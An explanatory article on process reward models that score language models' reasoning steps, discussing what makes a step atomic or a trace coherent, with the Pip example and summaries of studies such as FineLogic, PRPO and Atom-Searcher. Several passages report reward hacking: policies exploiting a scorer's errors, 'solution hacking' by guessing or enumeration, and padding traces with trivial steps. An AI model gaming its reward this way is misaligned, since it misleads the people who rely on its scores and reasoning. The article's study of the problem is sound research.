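# Reward models that judge the coherence and atomicity of reasoning steps

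## What reward models for reasoning steps are and how they are used

Language models usually solve a mathematics problem or a logic puzzle by writing out intermediate steps before they give an answer. A reward model for reasoning steps is a second model that takes these steps as input and returns scores meant to measure how good they are. Developers use the scores to choose between solutions, to steer a solution in progress, and to train the model that writes the solutions. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists work on code, images, robotics and software agents.

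### Traces, steps and scorers

The *reasoning trace*, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the full text of the intermediate steps. A *step* is one segment of the trace that receives its own score. Layout mostly determines where a step ends. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places the scores at boundaries such as newlines. The *policy* is the language model that writes the trace. It takes the problem and any existing steps, together called the *prefix*, and writes the next step.

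Take a problem that supplies three facts and asks whether Pip has feathers:

> All wrens are birds. All birds have feathers. Pip is a wren.

The policy writes two steps and then answers "yes":

> Therefore Pip is a bird.
>
> Therefore Pip has feathers.

An *outcome reward model* takes the problem and the complete solution and returns one score. In the usual version, which *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) formally defines, the score is the estimated probability that the final answer is correct. In the Pip example, that might be 0.97. Because the score covers the whole solution, it can't be used to tell which of the two lines made it high.

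A *process reward model*, or PRM, gives a score to each step in the light of its prefix. If *x* is the problem and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the steps, the score of step *t* is

*r*ₜ = PRM(*x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁; *s*ₜ).

The PRM therefore gives Pip's trace two scores. The first is for "Pip is a bird" given the three facts, and the second is for "Pip has feathers" given the three facts and the first step. If the policy had written "Therefore Pip can sing" on the second line, a good PRM would give the first step a high score and the second a low one, showing that the trace went wrong at the second step.

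The two kinds of model are harder to tell apart in practice than these definitions suggest, because many outcome reward models make a prediction at every token (a word or fragment of a word), all with the same label as the target. Lambert distinguishes them by what they estimate. An outcome reward model estimates whether the answer ends up correct, while a PRM estimates whether the steps are sound, and what counts as sound depends on where the training labels came from. Reward models also differ in how they produce a score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative scorers, which return a number directly, from generative ones, which first write a critique and then derive the number from it.

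### Choosing, searching and training

The simplest use of a score is to choose between finished solutions. In best-of-N, the policy writes N complete solutions to one problem, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. An outcome reward model gives each solution a single score, but a PRM gives each solution a list of scores, so the developer also needs a formula to combine the list into one number. With either model, the policy has to write N solutions instead of one, and the result can't be better than the best of those N.

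A PRM can also guide the policy while it is still writing. Suppose the trace has reached "Pip is a bird" and the policy proposes three continuations: "Pip has feathers", "Pip can fly" and "Pip is a wren". The PRM scores each against the same prefix, the system keeps the best one or few, and the policy continues from there. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran a search of this kind with 96 candidates per step and a limit of 15 steps. This lets the system drop a bad branch after one line instead of after a page. But one misjudged step can also remove a good branch for the rest of the search. In their early trials, choosing step by step at answering time gave 1 to 2 percentage points more wrong answers than choosing among whole solutions.

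In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), the PRM scores every step only after the policy has finished its trace. The policy then keeps the steps before the lowest-scoring one and rewrites the rest.

The remaining use of these reward models is to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, and each output receives a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make outputs like the highly rewarded ones more likely and others less likely.

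The reward may come once, at the end of the trace, or after every step. If a ten-step trace goes wrong at step seven, a single reward at the end penalizes all ten steps, including the six good ones, whereas step scores can distinguish the good steps from the bad ones. *ARBOR* (2026), a paper on training search agents, points to another advantage of step scores. Common training algorithms compare several attempts at the same problem and learn from the differences between their rewards. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, answer-based rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that problem, even when some attempts contained much better work than others.

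Reinforcement learning also needs a more reliable scorer than selection and search do. Those two uses leave the policy unchanged and only filter its outputs. Training shifts the policy toward whatever scores well, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can exploit a PRM's systematic errors without reasoning any better, which is known as reward hacking.

### Why checking the answer is not enough

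Many mathematics problems don't need a learned reward model, because a short program can compare the final answer with the known one and assign the reward. The program takes little compute and is hard to trick into accepting a wrong answer. However, it rewards any trace that reaches the right answer, even if its steps are flawed.

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a correct answer reached through a faulty step. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The policy correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and answered 12. The multiplication is correct, but the reason given for it is nonsense. A checker that looks only at the final answer would accept this solution. A PRM that worked as intended would give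 the first step a high score and the second a low one.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sort cases where flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer into types. One is numerical coincidence, as when a solver reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong. Another is an error that the question hides, as when the trace finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the problem asks only for the absolute value. A third is the "miracle step", where the correct result appears after a muddled derivation that doesn't support it.

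Mang and colleagues tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions and had the correct answers checked for faulty reasoning. They found it in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These are not rates for ordinary problems, because a small model had only ever answered these questions correctly by unsound reasoning.

A larger and newer study, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct, depending on the model, came from "solution hacking", which means guessing, enumeration or numerical search in place of the derivation the problem was meant to test. The share of hacked solutions rose from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on HLE, a benchmark of very hard questions. These counts came from an automatic judge. On 300 solutions labelled by experts with doctorates,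 the judge found only 61% of the hacks the experts had found, so Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds. But their agreement figures also imply that the experts had labelled as clean about a third of the solutions the judge flagged. Because the judge errs in both directions, the rates are better read as rough estimates.

A hacked solution can still be logical. In one case described by Ren and colleagues, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model estimated the sixth root, tried nearby primes, and multiplied until a set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it skips the number theory the problem was meant to require. But the match proves the answer, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. The logic of a trace depends on whether its steps follow from one another,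 not on whether it used the intended method.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for moving beyond answer-based rewards. Some tasks, such as proofs, have no final answer to check, because the statement is known from the start and the task is to derive it. Policies trained on answers alone also still frequently write invalid proofs.

### History

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used grade-school word problems and had people mark the first major mistake in 1,560 model solutions. A policy trained only on final answers gave about as many wrong answers as one trained to imitate human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but 19.8% of its right answers contained a faulty step, against 11.4% for the imitator. The ranges for these last two figures were wide and overlapping,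 depending on how strictly one read the raters. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected a larger dataset, PRM800K, with 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per test problem, their PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, their outcome reward model for 72.4%, and a simple majority vote over the answers for 69.6%. They did not train a policy on the scores. Human labels at that scale were expensive, and researchers soon turned to automatic ones. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes an early example, Math-Shepherd, which had a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counted how often it reached the right answer.

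### Practice in 2025 and 2026

PRMs have since proved more useful for evaluating complete or partial solutions than for training models. Liu and colleagues review the direct comparisons and find that PRMs often beat outcome reward models at selection and search on multi-step problems, provided that reliable step-level rewards are available. In reinforcement learning, the advantage is much less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes work better.

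The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known decision against PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the R1 team tried PRMs early on and dropped them. The team had trouble defining a single small step in general reasoning and telling right steps from wrong ones. It also expected a learned process reward to invite reward hacking and need repeated retraining. R1's first stage, R1-Zero, instead used simple rules that checked the answer and the format.

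Ten months later, the same company returned to using a learned judge of reasoning in training. The verifier that Shao and colleagues built for DeepSeekMath-V2 reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds, and grades the proof 1, 0.5 or 0. The grade then serves as a reward for training the model that writes proofs. With heavy computation at answering time, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. This kind of scorer is called a *trace-level reward model* because it rates the reasoning as a whole. It avoids the R1 team's first complaint, since the reasoning doesn't have to be divided into steps, but it doesn't give each line a separate score.

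Much of the 2026 work applies process rewards to search agents, language models that answer a question by issuing queries and reading web pages. Their steps include actions as well as inferences. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a PRM for these agents that judges each step by principles such as correctness, relevance and consistency. Labels are harder to get than in mathematics. *ARBOR* notes that estimating the value of an intermediate state can require returning to it and running new searches, and that a label of correct or incorrect does not capture the quality of a search well.

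### Text in, number out

All of these scorers receive text, but people hope the scores reflect the coherence and atomicity of the inferences the text expresses, and neither property can be read directly from the words. A trace is *coherent* if each step relies only on what the problem gave or earlier steps established. A step is *atomic* if it applies a single, minimal inference.

For example, "Therefore Pip has feathers" is a sound step in the original trace, but if the problem did not include "All birds have feathers", the same sentence would rely on a missing premise. "Being a bird, Pip must have feathers" expresses the same inference in different words. Line breaks are also an unreliable guide to atomicity, because a policy could put the whole argument on one line ("Pip is a wren, hence a bird, hence feathered"), and a system that splits at newlines would count one step where there are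 two inferences.

To judge the reasoning in a step, a PRM has to work out the inference from the words, but its training does not force it to. Training rewards correct predictions however the model arrives at them. A PRM can predict well by determining what follows from what. It can also predict fairly well from the wording, length and layout that sound steps tend to have in its training data. The two methods give similar scores as long as new traces resemble those it was trained on.

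## What makes a reasoning step atomic

Testing whether a step is atomic requires the premises it uses and a list of the moves that count as a single inference. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, gave a definition precise enough for a program to apply. They generated short logic puzzles, many of them about invented creatures, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 models write out solutions. A parser turned each sentence of a solution into a logical formula, and a program tried to derive that formula from the earlier ones. They called a step atomic if the derivation took exactly one application of a deduction rule, and non-atomic, or fused, if it took more.

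### One rule, applied once

The puzzles required only one rule, modus ponens, which lets you conclude "x is a B" from "all A are B" and "x is an A". In the problem about Pip, "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird" applies the rule once. "Pip is a wren, so Pip has feathers" is also correct, but it applies the rule twice and skips the line "Pip is a bird".

Let *d* be the smallest number of rule applications that lead from a step's premises to its conclusion. The step is valid if *d* is finite, atomic if *d* = 1, and fused if *d* is finite but greater than 1. A line that only repeats a premise has *d* = 0. Every atomic step is therefore valid, but many valid steps are not atomic. "Pip is a bird, so Pip can sing" is neither valid nor atomic, even though it looks like one small step, because no rule or given fact leads to its conclusion.

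A step can be valid and atomic without being relevant. Suppose the problem also supplied "All birds have beaks". Then "Pip is a bird, so Pip has a beak" would be valid and atomic, but it wouldn't help answer the question about feathers, and no later step would use it. Saparov and He measured utility, which is closely related to relevance, by comparing each step with a reference proof. When their best model got a proof wrong, the first step that departed from the reference was usually valid and atomic but didn't help with the proof. That model dates from 2022, but with any model, a trace can consist entirely of atomic steps and still not answer the question.

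### Which moves count as one

The value of *d* depends on the list of rules. In a footnote, Saparov and He point out that modus ponens in the form above is two steps in natural deduction, a standard system of formal logic. The first applies "all wrens are birds" to Pip and gives "if Pip is a wren, then Pip is a bird". The second combines this with "Pip is a wren" to give "Pip is a bird". Under that stricter list, even "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird" is a fused step.

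Allowing more inference rules can make more steps atomic. Modus ponens alone can't derive "all wrens have feathers" from "all wrens are birds" and "all birds have feathers", because the conclusion is about a whole class rather than an individual. With a rule that chains two general statements together, the same conclusion takes one step. Saparov and He called steps that need such additional rules "broadly valid" and counted them all as non-atomic.

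The same thing happens in algebra. Take the line

> 3*x* + 5 = 20, so *x* = 5.

Someone who solves such equations every day would count this as one move. A beginner would first subtract 5 from both sides and then divide by 3. A proof checker that starts from the axioms of arithmetic would need even more lines, because it would also have to derive 20 − 5 = 15. The three differ only in which moves they accept without further justification.

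Whether a step is atomic or fused depends on the list of rules being used. In a synthetic puzzle, the program that generates the problems supplies the list. Ordinary mathematics has no agreed list, which may be part of why DeepSeek's R1 team found it hard to define a single small step. Two careful annotators could therefore label the same line differently without either being wrong.

### What small steps buy and what they cost

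The main argument for atomic steps is that they show where an error is. If a policy writes "Pip is a wren, so Pip can sing", a low score doesn't show whether the error is in the step from wren to bird or the step from bird to singing. If the policy instead writes "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird" and then "Pip is a bird, so Pip can sing", the second line gets the low score, because not all birds can sing.

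Atomic steps are also easier to check. A checker can verify a single rule application by matching its premises and conclusion against the rule's pattern, but for a fused step it first has to find the missing lines. If ten moves are possible at each point, a step that combines three rule applications leaves up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 routes to search, compared with ten for an atomic step. A learned scorer doesn't run this search explicitly, but it still has to judge whether the conclusion follows without seeing the missing lines.

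However, smaller steps make the trace longer, and much of the extra text is trivial, such as 20 − 5 = 15. Each additional step also adds a boundary that a system can misplace and a score that the aggregation rule has to account for. A policy in training might learn to pad its trace with steps too easy to get wrong.

Skipping lines in a proof isn't a sign of poor reasoning. Saparov and He tried several standards for judging a whole proof correct and compared each with how often the model's final answers were right. The standard that required atomic steps matched answer accuracy poorly, and the match improved when they allowed skipped lines. They concluded that the strict standard may underestimate the ability to reason. Their model also skipped lines unprompted, as people do when they explain their reasoning aloud. On the longest puzzles about invented creatures, 2.4% of its steps were non-atomic,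 although every example in its prompt was atomic.

### Atomicity in models from 2025

*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied the definition to newer models. Its evaluation framework, FineLogic, checks each step for validity, relevance and atomicity. To check validity, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judges true or false whether the step's premises entail its conclusion. It judges atomicity in a second prompt. A step counts as relevant as long as a later step refers back to its conclusion. FineLogic reports the share of solutions in which every step passes, so one non-atomic step makes a fifteen-step proof fail.

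Zhou and colleagues compared training formats by fine-tuning two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on 12,700 synthetic logic problems with worked solutions. One version of the data had solutions in English. In a second, which they call structured, each solution defined its symbols, translated the facts into logical formulas, and then reasoned with those formulas. A third version used the symbols without defining them, and a fourth left out the facts that the proof did not need. The table shows results for Llama, with DeepSeek-R1 for comparison. The last column is the share of correct answers on FLD, a set of synthetic proofs up to 19 steps deep.

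| Model and training | All steps valid | All steps relevant | All steps atomic | Correct on FLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, examples in the prompt only | 4.5% | 17.4% | 1.6% | 41.0% |
| Llama, English solutions | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama, structured symbols | 35.0% | 15.4% | 24.7% | 63.2% |
| Llama, undefined symbols | 33.7% | 10.2% | 25.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, examples in the prompt only | 13.1% | 33.8% | 5.7% | 77.3% |

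Training on structured symbols instead of English nearly doubled the share of fully atomic solutions, from 13.0% to 24.7%, but lowered the share of fully valid ones from 40.9% to 35.0%. An atomic step must be valid, so every fully atomic solution is also fully valid. About 71% of the symbol-trained model's fully valid solutions were therefore fully atomic, compared with about 32% of the English-trained model's. The other two thirds or so of the English-trained model's valid solutions skipped at least one step.

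Zhou and colleagues attribute this to natural language, which tends to combine several rules in one sentence. The training data may not be the cause, because the English and symbolic solutions in their worked example have the same eight steps. GPT-4.1-mini may also recognise a step that applies one rule more easily in symbols than in English, in which case part of the gap comes from the judge.

The standard can be stricter than most human readers would require. In one solution that Zhou and colleagues mark as non-atomic, GPT-4o concluded B directly from A and "if A, then B and not C". FLD's reference proofs use two steps for this, one to derive "B and not C" and another to derive B from it.

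Models that produced more fully atomic solutions were not consistently more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 had the best accuracy in the table, yet only 5.7% of its solutions were atomic throughout. That low share may partly reflect an unfamiliar format, since the fine-tuned models had learned the dataset's step conventions. On FLD's longest proofs, with 16 to 19 steps, Llama did better after training on structured symbols than on English (58.5% against 46.0%). Qwen did worse (34.0% against 52.5%), even though structured symbols made both models' solutions more atomic. Llama's scores by proof length imply an overall FLD accuracy of at least 64.8% after training on structured symbols, but the reported figure is 63.2%. The small gap in overall FLD accuracy between the two Llama models is therefore too uncertain to support either format.

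The reliability of the atomicity figures depends on the judge. On 200 steps that people had checked by hand, GPT-4.1-mini was right more than 98% of the time, which means it made at most three errors. But FineLogic scores whole solutions, and if the judge gets 2% of steps wrong and the errors are independent, about 18% of ten-step solutions contain at least one misjudged step. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many of the 200 steps were fused. If nearly all were atomic, a judge that always answered "true" would have done about as well. The printed prompt also contains no list of rules, so what counts as one move depends on the model.

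The comparison between formats is more reliable than any single percentage, provided the judge errs about equally often on both. However, Zhou and colleagues used a prompted judge to measure 2025 models. They did not train a reward model on atomicity or use the judge's answers to train a policy.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

A reasoning trace must be split into steps before a PRM can score them. The most common place to split is at a line break. Another is at an explicit marker such as "Step 3". Markers give clear boundaries when the policy writes them, but Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) note in *PRPO* that they generalise poorly to models not trained to mark every step. A program can also split the trace before words that often begin a new step, such as "so", "wait" or "however". This needs no special training, but it splits in the wrong place when one of those words appears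 mid-thought.

Ding and colleagues use the policy's own uncertainty instead. Before each token, the policy assigns a probability *p* to every possible continuation, and the entropy of that distribution is

*E* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

Entropy is high where the text could go several ways. It is about 0.69 if two continuations have probability 0.5 each, but about 0.06 if one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01. Ding and colleagues cite earlier work that found spikes in entropy at connectives like "however", and their method cuts at the five highest spikes that lie at least ten tokens apart. A related method cuts at low-confidence tokens, which are tokens the policy generated despite assigning them a low probability. The two measures usually agree, but sampling can pick an unlikely token even when the distribution is concentrated, and then confidence is low without entropy being high.

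Neither signal measures whether the policy is making an inference. A policy can split its probability between two synonyms without drawing any conclusion, and it can give "feathers" a probability near 1 while making a deduction. The number of cuts also doesn't depend on the number of inferences. Five cuts always give six segments, so a 600-token solution is split into pieces of about 100 tokens, each of which may contain several inferences.

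Still, where the cuts fall matters a great deal. Ding and colleagues trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a reward that combined the answer's correctness with a PRM's score for each segment. When they cut at entropy spikes, the trained model solved 64.4% of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. It solved 29.8% when they cut the text into equal lengths and 2.4% when they cut at random. Before this training, the model solved 49.8% with four worked examples in its prompt. Training on answers alone raised that to 61.2%, so badly placed cuts were far worse than using no PRM. A likely reason is that a segment that stops halfway through a formula makes no claim the PRM can assess, yet every token in it receives the resulting score.

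The evidence for entropy itself is weaker. Its lead over answer-only training was 16 problems out of 500 on one small model, and the comparison of methods for splitting reasoning into steps did not include simply splitting at line breaks.

A language model can also split a trace into steps, and it can take the content into account. *CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first splits a trace at its most frequent kind of line break, leaving blocks of code whole. GPT-5 then merges pieces that are too small and splits those that contain several reasoning actions. It returns only the positions of the changes, so it can't alter the wording. The resulting units are atomic in a looser sense than Saparov and He's, because each unit is one action, such as breaking down the problem or verifying an earlier result, and a verification can easily require more than one rule.

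Li and colleagues then measured how many units a trace needed by having GPT-5 check whether a shorter path through it still established the answer. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged about 150 units, while the shortest sufficient path averaged about 12. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the averages were 22 and 12. Cutting a trace into small units therefore does not ensure that each unit is relevant. The figures depend on GPT-5's judgement at nearly every stage, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as R1's.

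### What one misplaced boundary does

Suppose the policy writes this about Pip, in a single paragraph:

> Pip is a bird. All birds can sing. So Pip can sing.

The first sentence follows from the facts in the problem. The second is an unsupported claim, and the third follows from the other two. If the system cuts after the first sentence, a good PRM gives "Pip is a bird" a high score and the rest a low one. If it cuts after the second sentence, the low score falls on "Pip is a bird. All birds can sing", and the remaining segment, "So Pip can sing", contains a perfectly good inference from the text before it. (Whether it deserves a high score when it rests on an unsupported premise is a question about coherence.)

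Both cuts contain the same words, but the step boundary determines which ones the low score covers. A system that keeps everything before the lowest-scoring step and rewrites the rest would keep "Pip is a bird" with the first cut and discard it with the second. In reinforcement learning, the second cut would penalise the policy for a correct deduction.

### Training on merged steps

Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that adding coarser steps to a PRM's training data helps slightly, which suggests that smaller steps are not always better. They had noticed that language models often write several correct steps in a row that repeat the same reasoning. Their method joins adjacent steps into one and gives the merged step the label of its last member. The PRM trains first on the examples that merge the most steps, then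 on progressively finer ones, and finally on single steps. When the PRM is in use, it still scores steps one at a time.

Hu and colleagues tried this with two base models, three training objectives and two sets of mathematics problems, using the human labels from PRM800K. A window of two steps raised best-of-N accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points, but by less than 2 in eleven. A window of four was less reliable. With an objective that ranks steps against one another, it gave the same accuracy as the unmodified method on one problem set and lower accuracy on the other.

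Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't find redundant steps. It merges all neighbouring steps, whether or not they repeat each other. The labelling rule can also hide errors. In their seven-step example, step four is wrong and steps five and six are correct. A window of three merges these steps, and the result is labelled correct because step six is correct. This makes sense if a label is meant to show whether the solution is still on course for the right answer, but less so if it is meant to show whether every inference holds.

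It is also unclear whether granularity caused the gains, because Hu and colleagues added the merged examples to the original data and ran no control with an equal amount of extra unmerged data. Still, the results suggest that a PRM can learn something from merged steps, at least for choosing between finished solutions.

### Do any rewards target atomicity?

A standard PRM isn't trained to score atomic steps higher. Uesato and colleagues' raters marked the first major mistake in a solution, so they would have passed a line such as "Pip is a wren, so Pip has feathers", which contains no mistake. The line would also score well if steps were labelled by whether the solution goes on to reach the right answer. A reward model can target atomicity only if its training labels distinguish this line from the two-line version. Two systems with "atom" in their names look like candidates for such a model.

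*Can Atomic Step Decomposition Enhance the Self-structured Reasoning of Multimodal Large Models?* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines an atomic step as "the minimal predictive action with semantic consistency", which may be one sentence or several. Its system, AtomThink, is designed for mathematics problems with images. The policy is trained on about 20,000 problems whose solutions a data pipeline has split into atomic steps, and it then writes one step at a time. If a filter catches a step that repeats earlier text or runs too long, the policy generates the step again.

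During inference, AtomThink can use a PRM to choose between candidate steps. The PRM is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an off-the-shelf, text-only model for mathematics. It scores the mathematical quality of each step, and AtomThink does not train it to check whether the step is minimal. Xiang and colleagues also trained a PRM that could read the images, but it did worse than the text-only one.

AtomThink's "atomic capability" score measures how often the policy reaches the right answer from the first few steps of a solution, not whether those steps are atomic. Xiang and colleagues give the policy these steps and let it finish the solution several times. If six of ten attempts succeed, the opening steps get 0.6. They then average these values over categories such as data extraction or causal reasoning. A long step that combined several smaller ones would score very well if it left only easy work to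 do.

AtomThink's accuracy results don't isolate the value of small steps. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with images, the version built on Llama 3.2 scored 57.1%, or 58.4% with the PRM. The baseline scored 47.5%, but it had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the gain may come from reasoning at all rather than from small steps. The results do show that reasoning in small steps doesn't require long traces. Without the PRM search, AtomThink used about 160 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,320 for LLaVA-CoT, which reasons through a fixed template.

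Atom-Searcher comes closer, because it scores each "atomic thought" during reinforcement learning. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Atom-Searcher*, built it to train search agents. The policy first learns from 1,000 examples to divide its thinking into tagged units with labels such as plan, reflection or risk analysis. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then scores every unit, and a formula combines the scores into one number, *R*(atom). The full reward is

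*R* = α·*R*(atom) + (1 − α)·*R*(answer),

where *R*(answer) measures the overlap in words with a reference answer. The weight α starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to zero by the end of training. The step scores therefore guide the early phase, when few answers are right, and then give way to the answer. A trace in the wrong format gets −1.

Here, too, the scorer did not learn to judge the size of a step. It is a prompted general-purpose model, with no training on labels that separate atomic steps from fused ones. The tags mark the units before the scorer sees them, and a "reflection" can contain any number of inferences. The format penalty can at most ensure that the policy writes the tags, and it does not limit what goes between them.

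Dividing the thinking into units still seemed to help. Without the tags, adding the scorer's reward barely changed the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks, which was 53.8 with the reward and 53.9 without it. With both the tags and the reward, the average rose to 56.9. Deng and colleagues suspect that the tags give the scorer something definite to assess. But they report no version with the tags and without the reward, so the gain could also come from the 1,000 examples, which a much larger model had written. Atom-Searcher also wrote about three times as much text per response as DeepResearcher, the earlier search agent used as the baseline, with neither tags nor scorer.

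Neither AtomThink nor Atom-Searcher trains a scorer to recognise atomic steps. FineLogic's judge does assess whether steps are atomic, but it is prompted rather than trained for this, and it is used only for evaluation. In synthetic logic, training labels would be easy to make, because deleting an intermediate line from a reference proof turns the next step into one that is still valid but combines two inferences. For ordinary mathematics, someone would first have to decide what counts as a single step.

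## What makes a sequence of steps coherent

Even if every step is atomic, a trace can be in the wrong order. Suppose the policy writes "Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers" and only then "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird". Each line applies one rule correctly, but the first relies on a fact that the policy hasn't derived yet.

### Four criteria for a step

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the standards that researchers apply to reasoning steps and sorts them into four criteria. A step is *factual* if its information matches a reliable source, which in a logic puzzle is mostly the problem itself. It is *valid* if it contains no logical error, *coherent* if earlier steps satisfy its preconditions, and has *utility* if it contributes to reaching the correct answer. The survey's example of an incoherent step is "Next, we add 42 to 16" in a trace that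 never explained where the 42 came from. The step is incoherent even if the addition is correct and 42 is the right number.

One step can fail several criteria at once, but variants of the Pip example pull them apart.

| Step | Factual | Valid | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird", written first | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers", written first | yes | yes | no | yes |
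| "Pip has feathers, therefore Pip is a wren", written last | yes | no | yes | no |
| "Pip is a wren, so at least one wren exists" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "So Pip can sing", written after "All birds can sing" | no | yes | disputed | no |

The second row shows a good trace whose steps a policy has shuffled. The premise "Pip is a bird" follows from the problem, but it appears only after the step that uses it.

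The third row's conclusion is true, and the step reads smoothly because the trace has just established that Pip has feathers. But the inference is bad, since plenty of feathered animals aren't wrens. Whether a judge catches this depends on its definition of validity. Some of the work that Lee and Hockenmaier survey accepts a step if the earlier text entails its conclusion, or even if the step merely doesn't contradict that text. The third row passes both tests, because the problem includes the fact that Pip is a wren. The step fails only if its conclusion has to follow from the premises it actually uses.

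Researchers also define "coherence" differently. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls a step coherent if it logically follows from the preceding steps, so a coherent step must be valid. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls steps coherent if they flow smoothly into one another with clear transitions. "Pip has feathers, therefore Pip is a wren" is coherent by Lee and Hockenmaier's definition, incoherent by Do and colleagues' definition, and could score well for flow. Coherence scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

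### Steps that rest on a mistake

The last row of the table is disputed because "established by earlier steps" can be read in two ways. Under the loose reading, a premise only has to appear earlier in the trace, so "So Pip can sing" is coherent and only the line before it is at fault. Under the strict reading, the premise must itself be supported, so every later step that relies on the claim about singing birds is also incoherent.

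The loose reading is better for finding where a trace went wrong, because it gives a low score to only one step, while the strict reading is better for deciding which conclusions to believe. Someone who labels steps to train a PRM has to choose one reading, or the labels will mix the two.

The labels that Do and colleagues collected fit the loose reading better. They hired six specialists in mathematics education to mark each step of 200 solutions for relevance and coherence. Half of the solutions were to grade-school problems and half to competition problems. Earlier datasets had already identified which solutions contained a wrong step, and some of these flawed solutions were still marked relevant and coherent at every step. Among the flawed grade-school solutions, 52% of those that passed both criteria throughout reached the right final answer, compared with 24% of the rest. An isolated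 mistake in an otherwise connected argument may be less likely to lead to a wrong answer than steps that don't connect. However, the comparison covers only about 50 solutions, all by older mathematics models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Neighbouring steps and whole traces

It is tempting to check coherence by reading each step against the one before it. That works for a simple chain, but many good arguments branch. Suppose a different problem says that Pip is either a wren or a robin, and that all wrens and all robins are birds:

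> Suppose Pip is a wren. Then Pip is a bird. Suppose instead that Pip is a robin. Then Pip is a bird. Either way, Pip is a bird.

The second line starts a new branch, so it doesn't need to follow from the first. The third line combines the two branches. A judge that compares only adjacent lines might mark the second line as a break in the argument, although the whole trace is coherent.

Branches also limit where a premise can be used. "Pip is a wren" holds only inside the first branch. If the policy wrote "Pip is a wren, so Pip is not a robin" after that branch ended, the step would rely on an assumption that no longer applied. A checker that only searched the earlier text for "Pip is a wren" would find it and wrongly accept the step.

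A trace can be incoherent even when every step fits with its neighbours, because distant steps can conflict. For example, a policy might use *x* for the number of apples in step 2 and for their price in step 12.

Judging a whole trace requires identifying which earlier steps each step uses and checking whether those earlier steps still hold. Some methods for comparing traces represent the links between steps as a graph.

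### Traces that change course

Models trained to reason at length often try an approach, abandon it and start again. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing measures were not designed for this. A wrong step that the model later corrects tends to get low validity and utility scores, because it leads to a contradiction and does not affect the final answer.

Pathak and colleagues give an example from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132, increased by 11. The model lists some factors of each number, misses the 3 they share, and concludes that the greatest common factor is 4, which gives 15. It then rechecks this by factorising both numbers into primes and gets 12. After expressing confusion, it repeats the prime factorisation, confirms 12 with Euclid's algorithm, and answers 23, which is correct. The judge gave the trace 2 out of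 5 on each of its four criteria.

A low mark for utility is easy to defend because the model did the same job several times. The mark for coherence is less obvious because it depends on the definition. The answer of 23 comes from the prime factorisation, which is sound, and doesn't use the mistaken 4. The steps that lead to the answer therefore have everything they need, which makes them coherent by Lee and Hockenmaier's definition. If coherence means smooth flow, though, the trace is clearly incoherent.

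To apply the first definition to such traces, a judge has to track retractions. Once the model has rejected 4, a later step that used it would be incoherent, just like a step that used an assumption from a closed branch. But models don't always retract a claim clearly. When the model writes "Hmm, so which is correct?", both 4 and 12 remain possible until it chooses one.

### The objection that coherence is subjective

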